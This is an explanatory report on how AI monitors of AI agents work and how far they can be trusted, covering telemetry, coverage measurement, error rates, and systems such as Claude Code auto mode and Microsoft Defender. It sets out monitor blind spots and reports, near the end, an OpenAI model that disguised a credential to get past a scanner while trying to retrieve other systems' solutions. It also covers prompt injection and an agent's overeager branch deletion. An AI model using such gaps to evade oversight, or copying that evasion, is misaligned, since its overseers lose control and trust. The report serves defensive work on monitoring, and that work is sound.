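# How Far AI Monitors of AI Agents Can Be Trusted, and How to Check Them

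## What an AI monitor of AI agents is, and what trusting it means

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text to its user, an agent can run a command on a server, change a file, send an email or make a payment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the field has no agreed definition, and used a similar one for that study: an AI system with tools that let it act. Nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls it sampled from its customers' traffic came from software engineering, which is why so many of the known examples involve code.

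Companies increasingly let AI agents work with little supervision, and some use a second AI system, called a monitor, to watch them. A monitor is an AI model or classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) that reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour is acceptable. If it isn't, the monitor raises an alarm or blocks the action. The monitor is often a language model itself, so it can misread a situation much as the agent can, and anyone who controls part of what it reads may be able to influence its verdict.

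An action is one tool call, such as a command, file change, web request or payment. A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results in one session. Telemetry means the records of an agent's activity that systems produce and engineers collect for monitoring and investigation. It might contain the whole trajectory or just one line per network connection.

Looking at an agent's whole trajectory can reveal problems that don't show up in any single action. It is normal for an agent to read a customer file or to upload a document to a website, but doing one after the other may be a leak. In its own study, Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, but for agents that customers had built on its models, it saw only individual tool calls and couldn't reliably join them into sessions.

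### One action, from request to reviewer

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went wrong. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of code, some stored on the programmer's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The agent had no malicious intent, but the user may have meant only the local copies.

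Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how such a command passes through the company's monitor for Claude Code. The agent issues the delete command as a tool call, and the surrounding software holds the call and sorts it by fixed rules. File reads and searches go straight through, as do edits inside the project folder, but a command like this one goes to the monitor.

The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A fast first pass answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked. If the answer is yes, a second pass reviews the same messages and tool calls and reasons in writing before it decides. In this case, the monitor would block the deletion because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

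The agent then receives the denial, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer path. The software stops the agent and calls in a human only after three denials in a row, or twenty in total, in a session. If there is no screen on which to ask a human, the software ends the process.

So a person gets involved late, and only after the monitor has denied several actions in a row. This route doesn't bring anyone in when the monitor wrongly allows an action.

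In Claude Code, the human at the end is the user. In a large firm, it may be a security operations team, which receives alerts from the firm's computer systems and works out which ones are real. The team sorts the alerts by urgency, investigates, and repairs the damage, for instance by revoking a stolen password. Some alerts can't wait in a queue. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

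Alerts about agents are hard to investigate because the action alone often proves little. When a log shows that an agent opened a file, the analyst still has to find out what somebody asked the agent to do and whose permissions it was using before judging whether it had a reason to open the file. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) makes this point and reports a survey in which just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to get from detecting an anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair. That figure covers all anomalies, including ones unrelated to agents. It also comes from Abnormal AI, a vendor of behavioural security products, which surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, as IT Brew reported in *Security professionals have a hard time defining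 ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

Those four hours begin only once somebody notices something. The detection lag is the time before that, between a harmful action and the moment someone responsible learns of it. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, a case that Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) cite in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*.

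### Why people hand this work to AI

The main reason to use AI as a monitor is the volume of activity to review. An autonomous agent system carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and the attacker's action log contained more than 17,000 events. A person who spent ten seconds on each event would need about 47 hours to read them all. Hugging Face instead ran AI agents over the log and reconstructed the timeline in hours, a job it estimates would usually take days. An AI model had also helped detect the intrusion by separating likely signals from daily noise in the company's security telemetry. This is the company's own account, and nobody gave the same log to a human team for comparison, but the number of events makes the claimed time savings easy to believe.

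Having a person approve each action beforehand could avoid the reading, but this gets less practical as the number of steps grows. In Anthropic's sample of customer traffic, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones (a model made these estimates, and it tended to report human involvement where there was none). Approval can also become a reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code.

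If an AI does the reading, the human bottleneck moves to reviewing what it flags. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, somebody still has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts. Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

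### The state of the practice

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field. It draws on 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and on three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 members of a NIST consortium. These add up to 216, although the survey also gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into themes.

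They arrived at six kinds of monitoring, each with its own question:

| Kind of monitoring | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives? |
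| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

An AI monitor that looks for harmful actions by agents falls mostly under security, but a firm that also uses it to enforce internal policy is doing compliance monitoring too. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

Overall, they find that everyone involved agrees monitoring is needed after deployment, but that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still "nascent". Workshop participants complained that they had no standard to measure their monitoring against, and that it was often unclear what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly.

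Rao and colleagues collected what practitioners and researchers said but did not test any monitors, so their work is good evidence that the field lacks agreed methods and much weaker evidence about how well any particular monitor performs. Their material also stops in mid-2025, which is a long time ago for AI agents, but later reports point the same way. Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that mature infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale did not yet exist. In the Abnormal AI survey that autumn, nearly half of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for an agent, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. With a split that wide, respondents may not all have been rating the same thing, as might be expected in an immature field with no common terminology.

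### Four questions in place of one

Without an agreed method, "can we trust this monitor?" is too coarse a question to get a useful answer. It helps to break it into four:

1. Does the monitor see everything the agents do?
2. Is it right about what it sees?
3. Does it stay right when someone wants it to fail?
4. Can an outsider check all of this?

A monitor can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions it reads, but only 60% of the firm's agent activity ever reaches it. It flags 54% of all harmful actions if they are spread evenly across the firm's agent activity, and fewer if they cluster in the part it doesn't read. A better score on the test set won't reveal this, because the test set only contains records that somebody collected.

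A monitor's coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches it. Gaps in coverage can be accidental. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed systems as a barrier, and Help Net Security relays a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, the team may see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. Developers also leave some gaps deliberately. Claude Code never sends its monitor edits made inside the project folder, on the reasoning that a programmer can review and undo them later. That seems a sensible trade-off, but any accuracy figure for the monitor then covers only the remaining actions.

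Counting a monitor's errors requires knowing the correct answers. In live use these are often late, expensive or missing, a problem that Rao and colleagues classify as missing "ground truth". An operator who checks only the alarms will find the false ones but not the cases the monitor missed.

Whether a monitor can be manipulated is a separate question, because good results on ordinary traffic are little evidence that it can't be. An outsider might try to change what a model does by planting text in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. The agent itself might also behave differently when it is being watched. Rao and colleagues name the detection of deceptive behaviour as the one barrier specific to security monitoring, and a workshop participant asked whether a model might be trying to subvert its monitoring set-up. A miss rate measured on agents that weren't trying to hide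 anything doesn't show how well a monitor would catch deception.

Even if everything so far is true, outsiders may have only the operator's word for it. Another participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Answering that question requires evidence that an independent person or body can examine.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

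To say how often a monitor is right, one sorts every action twice, once by whether it was harmful and once by what the monitor did with it. That gives four counts:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | a (caught) | b (missed) |
| Harmless action | c (false alarm) | d (rightly passed) |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets pass: b / (a + b). Many papers, and Anthropic in its account of auto mode, call it the false negative rate.
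- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags: c / (c + d). Its other common name is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of alarms that concern something harmful: a / (a + c).
- The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful: (a + b) / (a + b + c + d).

Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. Precision is the measure that an analyst with a queue of alerts actually experiences, and it depends on more than the monitor. Write m for the miss rate, f for the false alarm rate and p for the base rate. Then

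precision = (1 − m) × p / ((1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)).

The base rate p depends on the agents and their work, so two firms could run the same monitor, with the same m and f, and find that very different shares of their alarms are real.

For example, a firm's agents might carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The base rate is then 0.02%, or one action in 5,000. In the table, a + b = 20 and c + d = 99,980. A harmful action here is any action the firm would have stopped if it had understood what was happening, whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, influenced by planted text or pursuing a goal of its own.

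These numbers are invented, and a real firm would have trouble replacing them with its own, because it would need a monitor that makes no mistakes to count harmful actions exactly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, which would come to 800 a day at this firm. Many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are fine.

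## Recording what the agents do

All four measures depend on a record of every action. A language model doesn't produce this record, so engineers have to add code that logs what the agent does, or place a recorder between the agent and the systems it acts on. An action like the branch deletion is recorded in several places, each showing a different part of what happened.

### What each layer shows

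The model's input includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and anything the agent retrieved, such as files or web pages. An investigator would find the words "clean up old branches" there and learn that the user never mentioned the shared server. The investigator would also check the input for instructions that an outsider planted in a file, though the input alone doesn't show whether the agent acted on them.

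The chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. It might show that the agent noticed the request was ambiguous and guessed. But the text may not match what drove the action, and the operator can record only what the model's provider returns. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post from the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, that even a fully recorded agent run doesn't expose the model's private reasoning.

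Tool calls and their results, such as a delete command and the server's reply, come closest to a record of what the agent did. But a single command can start a script with hundreds of steps, and the tool record may contain only that command.

Microsoft notes that agents on a programmer's own computer run with the programmer's permissions. The code server's log may therefore record an agent's deletion under the programmer's name. Giving each agent its own account fixes this. An account's permissions show what the agent could do, which helps estimate damage but doesn't explain why the agent acted.

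Operating-system and network records show which program started, which files it touched and which addresses it contacted, but little about what those actions meant. For the branch deletion, a network record might show an encrypted connection to the code server and the amount of data sent. It would look much the same if the agent had only listed the branches.

### One record, field by field

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes shared formats and tools for telemetry. In its terminology, a span is the record of one timed operation, and a trace is a set of linked spans. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names so that a monitor built for one agent framework can read records from another. The example below shows the branch deletion as a tool-execution span. The field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and the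 values are invented.

| Field | Example value | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID, span ID, start and end time | (generated) | Part of every span |
| Span name | `execute_tool shell` | Recommended format |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `shell` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Run a command in the project folder | Recommended if available |
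| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` (the client software runs it) | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_7f3a` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `git push origin --delete old-login old-search` | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Two branches deleted | Opt-in |
| `error.type` | (absent, because the call succeeded) | Required if the call failed |

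The arguments and the result, the two fields a monitor needs most, are off by default because they may contain sensitive information. A firm that keeps the defaults will know that an agent used the shell at 14:03, but not whether it deleted anything.

The fields listed for this span don't identify the agent, the user or the permissions involved. The conversation ID belongs to the span for the model call, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes separately how agents are created and run. An analyst therefore has to follow the trace ID from one span to the next, which only works if the framework linked them. Some tool calls won't have a span, because application code often runs tools directly. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing recording code by hand.

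The conventions aren't stable. Every AI-specific field above has the status "Development", although some general ones, such as `error.type`, are stable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37, for instance, replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search that uses the old name will miss newer records without reporting an error. The conventions' old address now contains only OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice that points to a separate repository. Wang found no official release there as of 21 August 2026. The table follows an edition from before the move, so anyone building on it should check the names again.

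A firm can also end up running two versions at once, because OpenTelemetry asks the makers of older recording code to keep emitting the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones. Writing the version into every record and testing saved searches after each upgrade seems a small effort to avoid the resulting confusion. Vendors are adopting OpenTelemetry despite these problems. In October 2026, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude platform in public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

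### A deployed set-up: Microsoft Defender XDR with Agent 365

Microsoft's product for business customers combines most of these layers. Defender XDR is a security console that joins signals from devices, accounts and cloud services into alerts. Agent 365 registers and manages an organisation's agents. Microsoft labels Defender's protection of AI agents a preview.

*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), written for the consultancy Compass Security, says that each managed agent gets a directory identity with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. The other data Defender receives depends on where the agent runs. The table combines Scalzi's list with one from LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]*, lab notes by a company that sells managed security services.

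| Agent or assistant | What reaches Defender |
|---|---|
| Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool | Activity records, once an administrator has set up the licence and connectors |
| Custom agents in Azure or the firm's own code | Activity records, after developers connect the agent with Microsoft's toolkit |
| Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app on staff devices | Data from the agent's own interfaces, through a beta feature |
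| Claude Enterprise | Full activity, through its own connector |
| Personal Claude and ChatGPT accounts | Network records from monitored devices, with no prompt or response text |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot and Security Copilot themselves | Not among the agents Defender watches; Microsoft's compliance product, Purview, holds their audit records |

An agent that nobody registered, running on a device without Microsoft's sensor, is on neither list. Microsoft says Defender can discover more than 20 kinds of local agent, but at first it protected only two of them while they ran. Scalzi lists four, so the number has since grown. For the other kinds, an administrator may learn that an agent is installed and still have no record of its tool calls.

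Agents send their activity to Agent 365's observability service. The "Microsoft 365" connector forwards it to CloudAppEvents, a table that analysts search with queries. The rows have types such as `InvokeAgent` for the start of an agent and `InferenceCall` for a call to a model, and three more types cover tool use. A second connector, "Agent 365", supplies the alerts. CloudAppEvents also receives records from cloud services and devices, so it can hold a full account of one agent's activity but only a network entry for another.

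According to LevelBlue, the `AgentId` field in those rows identifies the caller and contains only zeros when a human starts the agent. The agent that was started appears in `TargetAgentId`, so an analyst who filters on `AgentId` alone will miss every run that a human started.

Records can also disappear without any error. In LevelBlue's lab, Agent 365 accepted telemetry for days while the table stayed empty, because nobody had switched on the Microsoft 365 connector. The receiving service returns a success code even when it drops everything. Microsoft documents a similar problem for Copilot Studio agents. With that connector off, Defender still blocks suspicious actions, but the alerts don't appear in the portal. LevelBlue advises searching the table for the agent's rows instead of relying on a dashboard. An operator could do this routinely by having each agent perform a known harmless action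 and then looking for the row for that action, which may take minutes to hours to appear.

A vendor can also change coverage from one day to the next, so a firm that has checked it may need to check again. Microsoft gave notice that organisations without an Agent 365 licence would lose these functions for Copilot Studio and Foundry agents from 1 July 2026. Customers' existing blocking rules in Agent 365 would stop working that day and stay off until someone rewrote them under a new menu, and its older connectors would no longer discover agents on other companies' clouds.

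### Inside the agent's process or outside it

The main design choice is where to put the recorder. Code inside the agent's own process can record the prompt, the arguments, the result and the order of events. If the process crashes, it may lose any records it hasn't yet sent. Anyone who can change the agent's software or settings, possibly including the agent itself, may also be able to change what the code records.

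A recorder outside the agent's process keeps working if the process crashes, but it usually captures less. Defender's device sensor is one of several options between recording inside and outside the process. It relies on hooks, which are points where the agent's software lets another program inspect what it is doing. pisinger's blog post *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* lists three: the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. These provide nearly as much detail as an internal record, but only if the agent's maker provides the hooks. For agents without hooks, Microsoft has a second setting that inspects their network requests.

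A gateway is a server through which agents send their calls to models and tools. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, a vendor's account of its own product, describes a gateway in public preview that automatically logs each call, the identity behind it, and whether it succeeded, failed or was blocked by a policy. The only change an agent needs is to be pointed at the gateway, but an agent that isn't pointed there leaves no record in its log. A firm that wants to use the gateway's count as a check on its agents should also block other routes on its network to models and tools.

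The system that receives the action may also keep a log. The code server's log shows that somebody deleted two branches, whatever happened to the agent's own record. A tamper-evident log would reveal any later change to that entry, but it can't make up for an entry that was never written.

A monitor needs the detailed internal records to judge an agent's intent, which is hard to judge from outside records. Outside records are good for counting actions, so a firm can use them to find out how many actions the internal records missed.

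### Measuring coverage by comparing records

Looking harder at the traces won't reveal the actions that are missing from them. The operator has to match them against a record that doesn't depend on the agent's process:

1. Choose something both records can count. One shell command may cause hundreds of operating-system events, so the analyst has to group those under the command that started them. Calls through a gateway are easier to count.
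2. Match each outside action to a trace. If the agent sends its trace ID along with the call, the match is exact. Otherwise the analyst has to use the machine, the account and the time, which gets unreliable when several agents share an account.
3. List what is left over on both sides, and sort it by agent, machine, tool and hour.

In a large firm, the second step is probably the hardest because the records come from many services with different identifiers and clocks. Rao and colleagues list this fragmented logging as a barrier.

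Take the firm with 100,000 actions a day. Suppose its outside records show all of them, and the agent traces account for 98,000. Then

coverage = matched actions / all outside actions = 98,000 / 100,000 = 98%.

This is also the monitor's coverage if the monitor reads every trace. If fixed rules keep some actions away from it, as in Claude Code, its coverage is lower.

If the 2,000 missing actions were a random sample, they would include 0.4 of the day's 20 harmful actions on average. A monitor that flags 90% of the harmful actions it reads would then flag 88% of all 20. If five of the 20 were among the missing actions, the same monitor would flag 13.5 on average, or 67.5%.

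Gaps in the record are rarely random. Writing code to record a new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, as OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains, so the newest agents are likely to be the worst recorded. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of that work, with engineers reviewing it. When a session crashes, its last actions are lost from the record, and these are often the ones an investigator wants. Anyone who wants to avoid notice also has a reason to act where nothing is recorded.

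Each group of actions in the missing 2% therefore needs an explanation. In this example, 1,700 of the actions might come from one new agent that nobody connected, and 250 from sessions that crashed before sending their last records. That leaves 50 without a known cause. The 98% average hides the new agent's coverage of zero, but connecting that agent is routine work. An investigator should examine the 50 unexplained actions, even though they are only one in 2,000 of all actions.

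The outside record may also have gaps. Suppose the traces contain another 500 actions that the outside record lacks, making 98,500 in total. The outside recorder then caught 98,000 of the 98,500 traced actions, or about 99.5%. If it caught the same share of all actions, the true total is 100,000 × 98,500 / 98,000, or about 100,510. The two records together contain 100,500 different actions, so about ten are in neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that an action missed by one recorder is no more likely to be missed by the other. That assumption will often fail here, since actions on a laptop that nobody enrolled are missing from both records, so ten is better treated as a minimum.

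### What to keep, and for how long

Snowflake, which sells storage and analysis for agent traces and so has an interest in firms storing more, says these traces are longer than those of ordinary software and contain more and larger spans. It adds that teams often sample or drop records to save money, leaving gaps when they need the data most. A simple calculation supports its warning for rare events. If the example firm keeps records of a random 10% of actions, it keeps two of the 20 harmful ones on an average day, and none on about 12% of days (0.9^20).

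Sampling single actions also breaks up sequences. If a leak consists of reading a customer file and then uploading it, a 10% sample contains both steps only 1% of the time. Keeping or dropping whole trajectories avoids this. It also helps to choose which trajectories to keep after the session has ended, when the log shows whether the agent deleted or sent anything. Choosing at the start of a tool call is harder, because the only field OpenTelemetry lists as important for sampling at that point is the operation name, which is the same for every tool call.

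Sampling is much less harmful if it happens after the monitor has read the full record. The firm then saves on storage without lowering the monitor's coverage, although it can't re-examine sessions whose records it threw away. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short entry for every action, recording the agent, tool, time and account, and to keep the full text only for flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest.

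Privacy is the main argument for recording less, since prompts and results can contain customers' data, passwords and employees' private questions. OpenTelemetry offers three options. The default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs. The second is to record them directly on the spans, which suits test environments, or production systems whose storage meets the privacy rules and can handle the volume. The third, which OpenTelemetry recommends in production where volume or sensitive data is a concern, is to store the text elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. Fewer people then need access to the text, but the operator must maintain a second store, and the conventions don't yet define a common way to write the reference.

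Removing sensitive details before storage protects people if the log leaks, but it can remove the evidence too. A monitor that reads a redacted upload may not be able to tell that the file contained customer data. An operator can avoid this by giving the monitor brief access to the full text and storing only the redacted version, but sensitive data could then leak from the monitor. With Agent 365, Microsoft leaves it to the developers and the customer to decide what the traces contain.

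How long a firm keeps its records should depend on how long problems take to discover. Microsoft keeps session data such as inputs and outputs in Defender for up to 30 days, and agent inventories and data shared with Defender XDR for up to 180 days. A firm that discovers a leak after six weeks may still be able to tell which agents it had at the time, but not what they read, unless it copied the session data elsewhere. Longer storage costs more and gives an intruder more to steal. In some cases the law sets a minimum. Where it doesn't, the firm's own past incidents are a good guide. If some took two months to discover, 30 days is too short.

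## Choosing what the monitor reads and when it steps in

With good records, an operator can choose what to pass to the monitor. The operator must also choose what kind of program the monitor is and whether the agent waits for its verdict before acting. More input isn't always better. A model that reads the whole session before every action is slow and expensive, and the agent's explanations or a hostile web page in that session may sway its verdict.

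### Rules, small detectors and large models

Fixed rules take the least computation to judge an action. They give the same result every time, and planted text can't change it. But a rule only matches the wording of a command, and programmers can write most operations in several ways. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide for auto mode that a rule for commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code to a server, misses other forms of the same command. A rule also can't check whether the user asked for the upload.

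Small trained detectors, often called guard models, classify text as safe or unsafe and are cheap enough to run on everything. A large language model costs more and takes longer, but it can compare an action with the user's request and apply a policy written in plain language. OpenAI uses one in Auto-review, the monitor for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more powerful models were better in tests at both recognising risk and working out what the user wanted.

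*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on two sets of coding tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary request leads to harm, such as a leaked password, if the agent carries it out naively. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks that hide destructive code inside a tool the user asks the agent to run. Each of these has a harmless version with the same request and command, so blocking that version is always a mistake.

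| What decides whether a command runs | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every command runs | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Rules, with a language model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Guard models (three tested) | 16.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, running on other companies' models | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
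| Caper, Wu and colleagues' own system | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Rules, guard models and a large model perform similarly on SABER. All of them judge the text of a command, which often doesn't show what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever a project's Makefile lists under "clean", so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Caper first runs the command in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. It then gives a language model a short report of which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state.

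The same language model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. So the monitor's input mattered more here than the kind of program it was. However, the monitor still needs a capable model. When Wu and colleagues gave the report to a weaker model, it blocked far fewer harmless twins, but the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The table may not be a reliable ranking. Wu and colleagues built both Caper and the YoloFS-Ext tasks, which test exactly the ability Caper adds. Each system ran each task only once, and auto mode didn't use its usual models. No attacker in either set adapted to Caper, for example by writing code that behaves differently in a sandbox.

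### Auto mode, step by step

The branch deletion passed through both stages of auto mode's classifier, but most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own permission rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then exempts reads and project edits, so the classifier mainly checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the machine. The classifier also checks edits to certain sensitive files inside the project, such as the repository's configuration.

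A user's old permission rules could undermine this arrangement. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Some of these rules would let an agent run any program, so Claude Code suspends the broadest ones while auto mode is on. Narrow rules stay in force, but a firm can suspend those too. Nearly every shell command then goes to the classifier, which delays commands that used to run instantly.

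The classifier's fast stage takes little compute because it outputs a single token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking, which would stop too many harmless actions if its answer were final. The reasoning stage's prompt differs only in its closing instruction, so the model can reuse most of the computation from the fast stage. The reasoning stage clears most of the false alarms but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the fast stage had flagged.

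Both stages apply criteria written in ordinary language. Under these criteria, the classifier must judge an action by its real effect, so if an agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. Only the user can authorise an action, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as authorisation. A user can lift some blocks, such as the one on overwriting shared code history, by naming the exact action. Other blocks, including the one on sending secrets outside the company, stay in place whatever the user writes.

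Anthropic has changed what happens after a block in two ways since auto mode launched. In most sessions, the refusal now gives only the rule that the action broke, without explaining the decision. An unattended session also no longer ends when it reaches the limit on refusals. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An operator who leaves agents running overnight should therefore count the refusals separately, since nobody is there to see them.

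When one agent hands a task to another, anything in that task looks like a user's request, which can mislead a monitor that relies on the user's words. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handover and the second agent's actions as it works, then reviews that agent's history before the first agent reads the result.

The software also needs a rule for when the classifier gives no answer, perhaps because a request timed out. In that case, Claude Code denies the action. But if the classifier is unavailable for the final review of delegated work, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note to verify the work first.

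### What the classifier doesn't read

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they don't influence its judgment of what the agent did. An agent can give persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Removing tool results from the classifier's input protects against prompt injection, since planted instructions usually arrive in a file, a web page or a program's output. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The classifier never reads the file, but it does read the agent's command to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

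The classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the tool results, possibly because a shorter transcript is easier to judge. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With only 52 cases in the test set, the result is suggestive at best, but it gives a practical reason to keep the user's messages.

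Because the classifier doesn't read tool results, it often can't tell where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a tool result listing the user's jobs, or it may have made the name up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against planted text.

The same loss affects decisions about confidential code. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier assumes a repository is private unless something it can read indicates otherwise. The agent may have just run a command showing that the repository is public, but its output doesn't reach the classifier.

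Some of the missing information can come from a more trustworthy source than the agent's transcript. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether there is any. Caper's report of effects works similarly, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could get into it. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads too. An operator should therefore know who can write to each input.

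### From single actions to whole trajectories

Auto mode's classifier reads earlier tool calls, but it uses them to judge one pending action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why controls on single actions weren't enough for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods.

OpenAI asked a model to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation system. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential, so the model disguised the credential to avoid detection. Steps that could each look acceptable on their own were leading to an outcome nobody would have approved.

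This pattern is common enough that *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) gives it its own category in a list of agent failures. The paper's example is an agent that reads sensitive data, sends it outside and then erases the traces.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI restored limited access after replaying some of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but gives no figures for false pauses.

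A pause disrupts work more than a refusal. When auto mode refuses a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way within seconds, whereas a paused session can't continue until a person responds. That delay may be acceptable for a suspicious pattern spread over several hours, but it would be hard to tolerate for every doubtful command.

Reading whole trajectories is also expensive. Imagine a session of 200 actions, each of which adds 300 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads each action once processes 60,000 tokens. One that rereads everything before each action processes

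300 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 6 million tokens,

or about 100 times as many. Models can reuse earlier computation when the start of a text hasn't changed, which lowers the bill. The operator can also run the trajectory monitor less often. Rereading after every 20 actions takes 330,000 tokens, but up to 19 actions may then happen before the monitor looks at them.

A longer input can also make single decisions worse. When the model read only the command and Caper's report of effects, 1.0% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% when it also read the full dialogue. These percentages represent small numbers of tasks, and the user's wording hardly matters in that test because the danger is in the tool. Still, the results give some reason to run a narrow check before each action and a separate, less frequent check on the trajectory, instead of using one model for both.

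### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor should be given the agent's chain of thought, the argument goes, because it can show intent, which actions often leave unclear. OpenAI's model wrote in its reasoning, and in its comments to the user, that it was taking these steps to get past the scanner. An analyst who saw only the commands would have had to infer that from oddly assembled text. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents reads the whole conversation, including chains of thought and tool outputs.

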